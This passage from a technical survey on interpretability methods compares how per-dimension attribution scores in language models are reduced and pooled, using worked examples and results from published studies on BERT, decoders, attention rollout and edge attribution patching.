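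Part of that collapse may be an artefact of the architecture. Both models subtract the average of each embedding's entries soon after lookup, so adding the same amount to every entry leaves the output unchanged. If Zaman and Belinkov took gradients before that step, each gradient's entries must sum to zero, and their mean would contain only rounding error.

However, a high correlation in this test does not establish faithfulness. Layer activation with L2 scored 0.697, second only to gradient times input, yet it only measures the activity at one layer and uses no information about which output the model chose. A method can therefore do well by picking up properties that a word shares with its translation, whether or not they affected the decision. The test also seems to favour unsigned scores in general, since signed methods that need no reduction also did badly. Removing words one at a time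 scored 0.148, and an estimate of Shapley values scored 0.228.

Zaman and Belinkov also compared attributions with words that people had highlighted as reasons for the correct answer in a separate English dataset. L2 raised the average precision of gradient times input from 0.395 to 0.651 and that of integrated gradients from 0.473 to 0.633. The highlights are also unsigned, since people marked which words mattered but not in which direction. A word with a large negative score therefore falls to the bottom of a signed ranking even if everyone highlighted it.

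Neither L2 nor the mean did consistently better in their removal tests. One test removed the top-scoring words and measured the drop in the model's confidence, where a larger drop is better. For gradient times input, L2 did better when the target was the top prediction (0.315 against 0.295), and the mean did better when it was the loss (0.307 against 0.298). The other test kept only the top-scoring words, so a smaller drop is better. For integrated gradients, L2 again did better when the target was the top prediction (0.267 against 0.286), and the mean when it was the loss (0.231 against 0.280).

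Methods also differed much less in these tests, with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 0.25 in the translation test. Zaman and Belinkov argue that deletion creates unnatural inputs, which add enough noise to hide real differences. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the reduction matters less for finding influential words than for getting consistent scores across languages.

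### Decoder models since 2025

BERT and XLM-R are encoders, which read a whole text at once. Most current language models are decoders, which predict each token from the ones before it. Researchers who study decoders have not agreed on how to reduce each token's vector of scores to one number.

Some methods keep the sign of the scores. *ABLE* takes the dot product of each token's embedding with its gradient, which is the same as summing gradient times input over the dimensions. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) carries the output vector of the correct answer back to the input of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and takes the dot product of the result with each token's embedding.

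Other papers discard the sign. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the L1 norm of the gradient as one of its comparison methods. *Jacobian Scopes* uses the L2 norm throughout, including for its versions of gradient times input and integrated gradients. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) defines a score that can never be negative. The score combines the flow of attention, the curvature of the output and the effect of masking a token, with L1 norms in the first two parts.

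"Gradient times input" is a signed sum in *ABLE* and an unsigned norm in *Jacobian Scopes*, so anyone comparing the method's results across the two papers is comparing different quantities.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's rewriting experiment on Gemma-2b is the closest thing to a test of the reduction on a decoder. The table gives the average share of tokens they had to mask (lower is better) for two sets of film reviews, using one of their three rewriting models.

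| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 | 33.5% | 29.1% | 41.4% | 42.1% |
| Gradient, L2 | 33.4% | 31.0% | 41.5% | 42.3% |
| Gradient times input, sum | 40.5% | 36.1% | 42.9% | 41.2% |
| Random | 44.6% | 43.8% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

The choice between the L1 and L2 norms hardly matters here, since their results never differ by more than 1.9 percentage points across all the datasets, models and rewriters. The signed sum is clearly worse than either norm on the fine-tuned model, but slightly better than both for the instruction-tuned model on IMDB reviews.

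The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sign, though, because the signed method also multiplies the gradient by the input. To isolate that effect, a test would compute gradient times input once and reduce the same scores with and without the sign. *Jacobian Scopes* has no signed version in its comparisons, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh have no unsigned version of gradient times input, so their results can't show whether the gap between 0.059 and 0.720 carries over to decoders. Experiments that plant a known shortcut in a model compare the mean and L2 more directly, and a later section covers them.

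### Norm-weighted attention

An attention weight is already a single number, but it multiplies a vector, and the length of that vector also affects how much a token contributes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is the vector that the head computes from that token. They propose measuring the token's contribution by the L2 norm $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$ instead of by $\alpha_{i,j}$ alone. For example, a token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.4. A token with a weight of only 0.2 contributes twice as much if its vector has length 4.

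This changed how researchers read BERT's attention to the separator token, a marker at the end of each text segment. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) had run 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT and found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. Judged by attention weights alone, separators look like one of the most important parts of the input, perhaps a place where the model stores a summary of the passage.

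Clark and colleagues doubted this. When attention heads processed a separator, they directed over 90% of their attention to separators, so they were not collecting information from the passage. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients also indicated that changing attention to separators would barely affect the model's predictions. Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply. One head, for instance, links direct objects to their verbs, and it mostly attends to the separator when processing words that aren't nouns.

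Kobayashi and colleagues reanalysed 992 passages from the same data and found that separators contributed little once vector length was included. Separators with larger attention weights tended to have shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), whereas ordinary tokens showed almost no such relationship (−0.06). The result contradicted the impression given by the raw weights and supported the explanation that Clark and colleagues had proposed. Other researchers avoided the problem by leaving out special tokens, which *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, describes as a common choice in attention studies.

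Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure against human word alignments. They used attention in a German-to-English translation model to guess which source word matched each translated word. In the best layer, the error rate fell from 29.8% with weights to 25.0% with norms, averaged over five training runs. Agreement with independent human alignments is better evidence than agreement with another attribution method, but matching words correctly is not the same as measuring their influence on the output.

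Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) found in *GlobEnc* that adding norms raised the rank correlation between attention and gradient-based scores from −0.11 to 0.44 on a sentiment task. Their gradient-based scores were L2 norms of gradient times input, so both measures discard sign, which may partly explain their agreement.

Norm-weighted attention can also miss cancellation between tokens. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (4, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 1) to a head's output. Their norms are 4, 4 and 1, but the two long vectors cancel, so the output (0, 1) comes entirely from the token with the smallest norm. The order of adding and taking norms also matters when combining heads. Kobayashi and colleagues add the heads' vectors before taking the norm, so opposing heads cancel. Pramanik and colleagues, who build on their work, take the norm within each head and then add the norms, which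 prevents cancellation between heads.

### Direction or sensitivity

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, explain why signed sums and norms can disagree without either being wrong. The L2 norm of the gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much a change in the input would change the output. The dot product of gradient and input measures saliency, which is the effect of the actual input on the prediction. In the linear model $f = 10x_1 + x_2$ at the input (0.1, 5), the output is ten times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$, but $x_2$ contributes 5 of the total output of 6.

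*Jacobian Scopes* gives the gradient's norm a precise meaning. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to a token's embedding changes the output by approximately the dot product of the gradient and $\delta$. Among all shifts of length $\varepsilon$, the worst case is the one along the gradient, which changes the output by approximately $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's L2 norm. That direction may not lead towards the embedding of any real word, so a high score doesn't mean that replacing the word would change the output much.

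This proof does not cover the L2 norm of gradient times input, the reduction that did best in Zaman and Belinkov's translation test. That norm has a different meaning. If each entry of an embedding randomly grows or shrinks by 1%, the output typically changes by 1% of the L2 norm. If all the entries grow by 1%, the output changes by 1% of the sum of the scores. If an adversary chooses whether each entry grows or shrinks by 1%, the output changes by at most 1% of the L1 norm. Treating token A's scores as gradient times input, these changes are 0.043, 0.005 and 0.065.

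Norms of gradient times input also depend on the coordinates in which the model stores its embeddings. With the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient (1, −1), the products are (1, −1), their sum is 0 and their L2 norm is 1.41. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the embedding into (1.41, 0) and the gradient into (0, −1.41). Both products are now zero, so the token's score falls from 1.41 to 0, even though a model that stored rotated embeddings and undid the rotation in its first layer would give exactly the same outputs. The signed sum of the products and the L2 norm of the plain gradient don't change under rotation, which is a good reason to prefer them for claims about what the model computes.

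Norms are useful in practice because a signed sum can be a small difference between large numbers. If 768 entries have size 1 and random signs, their L1 norm is 768, but their sum is typically about 28 in size, and modest changes to the entries can reverse its sign. A sum near zero is also ambiguous, because the token may have had little or no effect, or it may have had strong effects in opposite directions.

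Analysts should therefore choose the reduction based on the claim they want to make. To claim that a word pushed the classifier towards "complaint", they need a signed sum, because a norm doesn't show the direction of the push. The claim that the classifier ignores tone requires small norms for the tone words as well as small sums, because positive and negative scores can cancel in a sum.

Computing both the sum and the L1 norm takes no extra passes through the model. Dividing the absolute value of a token's sum by its L1 norm shows how much cancelled. The result is 1 for B and C, where nothing cancelled, and 0.08 for A. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does something similar for connections between parts of a model. Alongside signed attributions, it computes a version that ignores sign, to find strong connections whose effects cancel across examples.

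## Pooling scores over subtokens, sentences and examples

A reduction gives each token one score, but most claims are about larger units, such as a word that the tokenizer split, a sentence, a system prompt, or a word's role across thousands of messages. To score such a unit, the analyst has to pool the scores of its tokens.

### Three words, four rules

For a word whose subtokens have scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the common pooling rules are

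$$\text{sum} = \sum_j s_j, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_j s_j, \qquad \text{first} = s_1$$

Suppose a tokenizer splits "overcharged" into four pieces, leaves "late" whole, and splits "unfair" into "un" and "fair". In a hypothetical complaint, their scores are:

| Word | Subtoken scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcharged | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
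| late | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| unfair | 0.6, −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The sum, the mean and the maximum each rank a different word first. "Overcharged" has the highest sum because its four modest scores add up. The mean divides by the number of pieces, which puts "late" first. The maximum puts "unfair" first because it ignores the −0.3 for "fair". The first-subtoken rule also puts "unfair" first, but only because the word's higher score is on its first piece, "un". If the two scores were swapped, "unfair" would score −0.3 under this rule and rank last.

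The sum and the mean can rank words differently because words have different numbers of subtokens, which isn't an issue in a reduction. Only the sum preserves completeness. The sums for the three words add up to 1.5, the same total as the seven subtoken scores, while the means add up to 0.825.

The maximum can also get the direction wrong. A word whose subtokens score 0.1 and −0.9 has a maximum of 0.1, which looks like weak support for the output. Taking the score with the largest absolute value, and keeping its sign, gives −0.9.

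### Length bias

The same arithmetic applies to longer stretches of text. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a chatbot's reply owes more to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or to the user's message. The system prompt has 400 tokens with an average score of 0.002, and the user's message has 20 tokens with an average of 0.02. Summing the scores gives 0.8 for the system prompt and 0.4 for the user's message, so by that measure the system prompt contributed twice as much, even though the user's message has a mean score ten times higher.

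Both results are correct. The sum measures a segment's total contribution, and the mean measures its average contribution per token. If the developer added 400 tokens of boilerplate that scored zero, the system prompt's mean would halve and its sum would stay the same. The maximum can't be calculated from the averages. If one system-prompt token scored 0.3, the system prompt would rank first by maximum, even if its other 399 tokens averaged only 0.00125.

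Segment length affects pooled scores even when no token has any effect. Suppose every score is independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The sum then has a standard deviation of 0.2 for the 400-token system prompt and about 0.045 for the 20-token segment, so long segments tend to get the most extreme sums. The standard deviation of the mean is 0.0005 for the system prompt and about 0.0022 for the 20-token segment, so short segments tend to get the most extreme means. Long segments also tend to get the highest maximum. Here, the highest score has a 95% chance of being in the system prompt, which contains 400 of the 420 scores.

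Unsigned scores make the problem worse for sums, because positive and negative noise can no longer cancel. If the noise is normally distributed, its absolute values add up to about 3.2 for the system prompt and 0.16 for the user's message. An analyst can measure this bias by shuffling the token scores across the whole prompt many times and pooling them again each time. The average gap between segments after shuffling comes from length alone.

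### Different tokenizers and languages

Tokenizers tend to split words into more pieces in languages that were rare in their training text. Suppose that in English, a content word and a function word are one token each, with scores of 0.6 and 0.3. In another language, the content word becomes three subtokens with scores of 0.2 each, while the function word is still one token with a score of 0.3. Summing the subtoken scores ranks the content word higher in both languages. Taking their mean or maximum gives the content word 0.2 in the second language, which ranks it below the function word. An analyst using either of these rules might conclude that the model relies more on grammar in that language, even though only the tokenization differs.

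Summing also has a problem, because splitting a word into more subtokens can raise its total when the scores are unsigned. If the three scores were 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4, their signed sum would still be 0.6, but their absolute values would add up to 1.2.

Removal methods are sensitive to the split in another way. Suppose removing a whole three-piece word gives a score of 0.6. If the model can recognise the word from any two pieces, removing one piece at a time gives scores that add up to zero. If losing any piece makes the word unrecognisable, each piece scores 0.6 and the total is 1.8.

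Comparing models with different tokenizers raises the same difficulties. Spreading scores over characters, as *ABLE* does, gives the models shared word boundaries, but it can't correct scores that tokenization has already distorted.

### Conventions in published work

Researchers have not settled on one pooling rule. Sarti and colleagues kept the first subtoken of each occupation in their Turkish study. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) labels every subtoken of a word 1 if human annotators marked any of them as important, which is the same as taking the maximum of the word's 0 and 1 labels.

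*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method that explains an answer by tracing influence from the prompt through the text the model wrote before answering. CAGE first scores the influence of every earlier token on every generated token. To get the influence of one sentence on another, it averages the scores for every pair of tokens between them, which means 200 scores for a prompt sentence of 20 tokens and a generated sentence of 10. It then sets negative values to zero and rescales the influences on each generated sentence to add up to 1.

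Averaging token scores instead of summing them changes these shares. Suppose one prompt sentence has 40 tokens that each score 0.02, and another has 5 tokens that each score 0.04. Summing the scores gives the long sentence 80% of the influence (0.8 of 1.0), while averaging them gives it 33% (0.02 of 0.06).

The pooling also differs between the methods that Walker and Ewetz compare. Their integrated gradients scores go through this averaging, but their perturbation method replaces whole sentences and measures the effect directly. In a test on maths problems with Llama 3 3B, they measured what percentage of the relevant prompt sentences received close to an equal share of the attribution. Without the graph, the figure was 55% for integrated gradients and 24% for perturbation. Part of that gap could come from the pooling rather than the methods. The paper's main comparison, with and without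 the graph, doesn't have this problem because both sides use the same sentence scores.

The distractors in that test were copies of the two-word text "Unrelated sentence." Summing would tend to give them low scores simply because they are short, so averaging makes the test harder for gradient methods.

### Leaving out punctuation and special tokens

Many analysts drop some tokens, such as BERT's separator, before ranking the rest, which changes the remaining tokens' shares of the total score. If a start marker scores 0.5, "refund" 0.2 and a full stop 0.3, "refund" accounts for 20% of the total. Dropping the marker raises its share to 40%, and dropping the full stop too raises it to 100%.

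Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested whether attribution methods favour particular tokens or positions when no token predicts the label. They trained BERT and ModernBERT on 20-token sequences with random labels, using ten random seeds per model, and recorded which token scored highest under each of six attribution methods. They removed the start and end markers after computing the scores, but kept and studied the punctuation.

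Since no token or position predicts a random label, the top tokens should be spread evenly. Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from an even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In one of their three datasets, every sequence contained the same set of different punctuation marks in random order:

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
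|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Average of six methods | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

An analyst using plain gradients could easily conclude that ModernBERT relies on a few punctuation marks and BERT on certain positions. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on average in two of the three datasets and tied in the third, but it had more token bias in all three.

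Some of this bias may come from the models. A classifier can memorise random labels in its training data and become sensitive to certain positions, and an uneven spread of scores would then be partly faithful to the model. Kamp and colleagues therefore also compared the methods on the same models. The plain gradient differed most from the other methods on position in five of six combinations of dataset and model, which suggests that the method contributes to the bias.

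They also tested a real task, detecting whether a text describes a cause and its effect, on which both models achieved F1 scores above 0.98. ModernBERT's top-scoring tokens under integrated gradients included verbs such as "made" and "change", but also punctuation and determiners. The methods gave top scores to function words and punctuation more often in texts without a causal relation, which had no causal word to find. Excluding punctuation would therefore change the results more for these texts than for causal ones, and would hide the problem of punctuation receiving high scores.

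This experiment also controls well for sentence length. Each text had three sentences, and Kamp and colleagues counted how often each one contained the top-scoring token. This is a form of maximum pooling, so it favors longer sentences. The researchers presented each set of sentences in all six orders, so that a long sentence appeared equally often in every position. BERT's top token still fell slightly more often in the last sentence, which length cannot explain.

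### A conclusion that held under three pooling rules

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, tested whether attribution can find the one example in a prompt that teaches a model the right rule. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or double the number of letters. Only one example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model then has to apply the rule to a new input.

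Ye and colleagues created 360 questions for each of six tasks and tested six models from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families. Five of the tasks had a single decisive example of this kind, and the sixth asked the model to look up a value from earlier in the prompt. They fine-tuned the models on the tasks and left out questions the models answered wrongly. Each example's score was the sum of its tokens' scores. With ten examples in the prompt, picking one at random would find the decisive one 10% of the time.

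Erasing whole examples generally worked best. Among the gradient-based methods, the simple gradient norm tended to do best and integrated gradients did worst. Ye and colleagues repeated the analysis with the maximum instead of the sum and found the same overall pattern. In a third version, they averaged the token embeddings in each example and computed one score for the result. This made little difference except for input times gradient on a task called Pos-Title, where the label depends on whether a sentence contains an adjective or on whether it is in title case. This method multiplies the gradient by the embedding, so it may be especially sensitive to averaging the embeddings first.

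The checks have limits. Ye and colleagues present them as charts, without measuring how closely the results agree. Switching from the sum to the maximum could not have changed the erasure scores, because erasing a whole example involves no pooling. The examples within a task also follow the same template and are similar in length, which leaves little room for length bias.

Pooling mattered more when the prompt contained different kinds of segments. Ye and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27B-IT to solve the letter-counting task step by step and measured how much of the attribution for the final answer went to the model's written reasoning rather than to the examples.

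| Method | Share on reasoning, sum | Share on reasoning, maximum | Decisive example ranked first, sum | Decisive example ranked first, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 82.1% | 82.1% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Gradient norm | 35.4% | 19.2% | 12.4% | 14.5% |
| Input times gradient | 23.0% | 23.1% | 14.9% | 9.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 42.9% | 7.5% | 8.9% | 9.9% |

With integrated gradients, the reasoning gets 43% of the attribution under the sum and less than 8% under the maximum. An analyst could cite the first figure as evidence that the answer depended on the written reasoning, and the second as evidence that it mostly didn't. Switching from the sum to the maximum also changes the best method for ranking the decisive example first, from input times gradient to the gradient norm. These accuracies are all close to chance, though, and the gradient norm is the best at placing the example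 in the top two under both rules.

### Dilution in training-data attribution

Training-data attribution assigns scores to the documents a model learned from, rather than to the words in its prompt. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the standard way of pooling scores can hide the right documents almost completely.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught each one. In one task, the facts were about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. Between 1 and 50 documents described each function, in styles ranging from a tutorial to a cheat sheet. They then asked the model for a function's output and used several attribution methods to rank all the training documents. For a fact with ten documents, for example, they measured the share of those ten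 that ranked in the top ten.

Many of these methods compare the gradient for the question with the gradient for each document. The document's gradient is an average over its tokens, so its score is an average of token scores. Most tokens in a document carry no information about the function's output, and they dilute the scores of the few that do. Suppose a 240-token document has five tokens that score 1, and the rest score 0. Its mean is 0.021. A 12-token document with one token that scores 0.5 and the rest 0 has a mean of 0.042 and ranks higher, although its sum is a tenth as large.

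Yu and colleagues created this situation by adding distractors that copied the wording of the questions but described other functions. The distractors were about 12 tokens each, while the real documents averaged about 240 to 270. The table shows results for two methods with 50 facts, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact. Grad-Dot multiplies the two gradients directly, and EK-FAC also corrects for the curvature of the training loss.

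| Loss and pooling | Grad-Dot | EK-FAC | Grad-Dot, distractors | EK-FAC, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, mean | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Cross-entropy, sum | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Cross-entropy, top 10 tokens | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Log-odds, mean | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Log-odds, sum | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Log-odds, top 10 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

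Without distractors, the documents are similar in length, and the sum and the mean give the same results. When short distractors are added, the sum does much better than the mean. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens removes most of the length bias, because every document then contributes the same number of tokens.

For the training documents, the log-odds rows replace the usual cross-entropy loss with the negative log-odds loss, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which removes the factor $1 - p$ derived earlier from the gradient. Under cross-entropy, if the token that states the fact is well-learned and has a probability of $p = 0.99$, that factor shrinks its gradient to 1% of what it would be without the factor.

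Changing both the loss and the pooling raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods, averaged over all tasks and settings. Pooling alone doesn't account for this gain. With distractors, Grad-Dot's recall rose from 0.00 to 0.14 when only the pooling changed, to the top ten tokens, to 0.05 when only the loss changed, and to 0.99 when both did. For EK-FAC, the pooling change alone produced most of the improvement.

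The top-ten rule doesn't always help. With distractors, TrackStar, which rescales each document's gradient to a fixed length, scored 0.18 with the mean and 0.13 with the top ten tokens. On a harder task with invented sorting rules, EK-FAC reached only 0.55 with the top ten tokens and the log-odds loss, while a simple word-matching search found every document.

Yu and colleagues also tested their changes on FTRACE-TREX, an existing dataset of facts and the sentences that state them. They removed the 11,522 highest-ranked training examples, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy fell on 50 facts. With the log-odds loss, switching to the top ten tokens increased the drop from 44 to 46 percentage points for EK-FAC and from 22 to 23 for Grad-Dot. When they removed only 5,000 examples, the switch reduced Grad-Dot's drop from 22 to 16 points. The examples in this dataset come from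 single sentences, so they may contain little irrelevant text to dilute the scores.

### Averaging over examples

When analysts pool a word's scores across messages, positive and negative scores can cancel, as they did for "refund" earlier. The same can happen within one token's vector. Taking absolute values before pooling prevents this. Researchers looking for circuits also have to choose between signed and absolute scores when they pool over token positions.

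Taking absolute values also stops noise from cancelling. If a word has no effect and its scores are normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, its signed mean over 10,000 messages will almost certainly be within 0.003 of zero. Its mean absolute score will be about 0.08 however many messages the analyst adds, so it would rank above a word that reliably scores 0.05. Mean absolute scores therefore need a baseline, such as the scores of words that cannot matter.

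As in a reduction, the result also depends on when the analyst discards the signs. Suppose "unfair" has subtoken scores of 0.6 and −0.3 in one message, and −0.6 and 0.3 in another. Summing the subtokens and averaging over the two messages gives 0. Taking absolute values after summing the subtokens gives an average of 0.3, and taking them before gives 0.9.

Frequency has the same effect across a dataset as length does within a prompt. Suppose "refund" appears in 10 of 1,000 messages and scores 0.8 each time, while "the" appears in 900 and scores 0.02 each time. Their totals are 8 and 18, but their averages over the messages that contain them are 0.8 and 0.02.

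Messages with large scores can also dominate an average. Suppose tone scores 0.02 and subject matter 0.01 in each of two messages, while in a third message tone scores 1 and subject matter 3. The averages are 0.35 for tone and 1.01 for subject matter. If the analyst first rescales the scores in each message to add up to 1, the averages become 0.53 for tone and 0.47 for subject matter, which reverses their order. Such differences in scale are common when the target is a probability.

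### Cut-offs

A top-k rule, which keeps only the k highest scores, treats near-ties as real differences. With scores of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.02, a top-one rule keeps the first token and drops the second, and a top-three rule includes a token that hardly matters. A fixed k also selects a larger share of a short text than of a long one.

Mihaila's study is an example of how a cut-off can affect a comparison of methods. It introduces ExpNet, a small network that learns from human annotations to predict important tokens from BERT's attention. To compare ExpNet with twelve established methods, Mihaila kept each established method's top 3 tokens for film reviews, 15 for a grammar dataset and 9 for hate speech, based on the average number of words people had marked. ExpNet instead selected every token it gave a probability above 0.5, so the number it selected could vary.

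With these cut-offs, ExpNet had the highest F1 score on all three datasets. F1 is higher when a method selects more of the words that people marked and fewer others. Mihaila also used AUROC, which needs no cut-off and measures how often a marked token ranks above an unmarked one. On AUROC, ExpNet was best only on film reviews, and some gradient-based methods did slightly better on the other two datasets.

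The grammar results show that a cut-off can leave little difference between methods. The twelve established methods had F1 scores between 0.323 and 0.356, all below the 0.387 from marking tokens at random. On film reviews, where the cut-off was three tokens, the same methods ranged from 0.133 to 0.350.

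## Choosing layers, components and ablations

The previous sections mostly covered scores for input tokens. Scores computed at a later layer, or for a component such as an attention head, can lead to a different conclusion even if the analyst makes no mistake.

### Why layers disagree

The choice of layer matters partly because attention mixes information across positions. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) studied a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown token, measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer, and compared these effects with the attention weights. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the sixth. An analyst who looked only at the first layer could conclude that attention picks out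 the words that matter, whereas the third layer would suggest that it doesn't.

Activations also differ in scale between layers, which can distort comparisons of gradient norms. Suppose one layer makes a vector ten times longer and the next layer divides it by ten before using it. The output is the same, but the gradient with respect to the longer vector is ten times smaller, so gradient norms make that layer look a tenth as important. Gradient times activation is unaffected because the two changes cancel.

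Removing a component creates a different problem because later components can compensate for it. Suppose a head normally adds 3 to a logit, and a later head that normally adds nothing adds 2 when the first head is missing. Removing only the first head lowers the logit by 1, and removing only the later head changes nothing, but removing both lowers the logit by 3. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a method for finding the backup components, starting from a known set of primary heads.

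### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace attention back to the input tokens. For each layer $\ell$, the analyst averages the attention weights over all heads to get a matrix $\bar{A}_\ell$, whose rows show where each position's attention goes. Each layer also adds its input to its output, through what is known as a residual connection, so a position keeps some of its own information. Rollout assumes an equal split between the two:

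$$\hat{A}_\ell = 0.5\,\bar{A}_\ell + 0.5\,I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying the matrices, $\hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1$, adds up all the paths from each input token to each final position.

A hypothetical two-layer classifier reads its answer from a start marker. In layer 2, the marker puts 0.8 of its attention on "slow" and 0.2 on "refund". In layer 1, "slow" puts 0.8 of its attention on "refund" and 0.2 on itself, while the marker and "refund" attend only to themselves.

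| Score at the start marker | refund | slow |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 attention alone | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rollout without residual connections | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Rollout with a 50% residual share | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Rollout with an 80% residual share | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Rolling up the layers reverses the ranking, because much of what the marker reads at "slow" came from "refund". Raising the assumed residual share to 80% reverses it again. (The remaining score in the last two rows belongs to the marker itself.)

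In the verb experiment, rollout raised the sixth-layer correlation from 0.29 to 0.71, barely above the 0.69 from raw attention in the first layer. On film reviews with a small pretrained model, Abnar and Zuidema compared attention with gradients instead, and neither raw attention nor rollout had a correlation above 0.13 in any layer they reported.

Modarressi and colleagues examined rollout more closely in 2022, using BERT fine-tuned on film reviews. They compared maps from a single layer with maps rolled up from the first layer, and used gradient times input as the reference. At layer 12, the rank correlations were:

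| What the map includes | Layer 12 alone | Rolled up |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Plus measured residual connections | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Plus both layer normalisations | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Rollout made a large difference only when the maps included the residual connections. Assuming an equal split between the residual connection and attention was a poor choice, because BERT's layers preserve a token's own information more than they mix in information from other tokens. With raw attention weights, rollout scored −0.24 using the equal split and 0.19 using measured shares.

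Including more of the network in the analysis didn't always raise agreement with the reference method. Each BERT layer has two normalisation steps, and adding only one of them lowered the rolled-up scores' agreement from 0.73 to −0.21. Modarressi and colleagues suggest that the two steps have extreme weights that partly cancel. Their reference is another attribution method, so agreement with it can't establish which map is right.

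Rollout also explains less than its maps suggest. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout doesn't depend on which class is being explained, so it can't show why a classifier chose "complaint" over "other". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

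Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours early tokens in decoders, because later positions can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. For example, with three tokens, two layers and attention spread evenly over every visible token, rollout from the last position assigns 0.32 to the first token and 0.24 to the second.

### Edge attribution patching

Researchers who look for circuits treat a transformer as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, and its edges carry the output of one node to a later one. Many of these researchers study GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). For example, the correct next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" is "Mary".

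Patching every edge separately is slow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect with a gradient instead:

$$\text{score}(e) = \left|\,(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}\right|$$

Here $e_{\text{clean}}$ is the activity on an edge for the original prompt, $e_{\text{corr}}$ is its activity for an altered prompt, and $L$ is the output metric. The formula resembles gradient times input, with the altered prompt as the baseline. Scoring all the edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, so 100 pairs need 300 passes. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges separately would take more than three million passes for the same pairs.

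The shortcut assumes that the metric changes linearly with the edge's activity. If the first tenth of the change moves the metric by 0.2, the estimated total is 2, even if the curve then flattens and the true effect is 1. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relationship between estimated and actual effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large as the actual effects. Even so, the method recovered published circuits better overall than ACDC, a slower algorithm that patches edges one by one and drops those with little effect.

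The method fails completely when the metric is KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the original ones. KL divergence is zero before any patching and can't be negative, so its gradient at that point is zero and so is every edge's score. Syed and colleagues used task metrics such as the logit difference, which for this prompt is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

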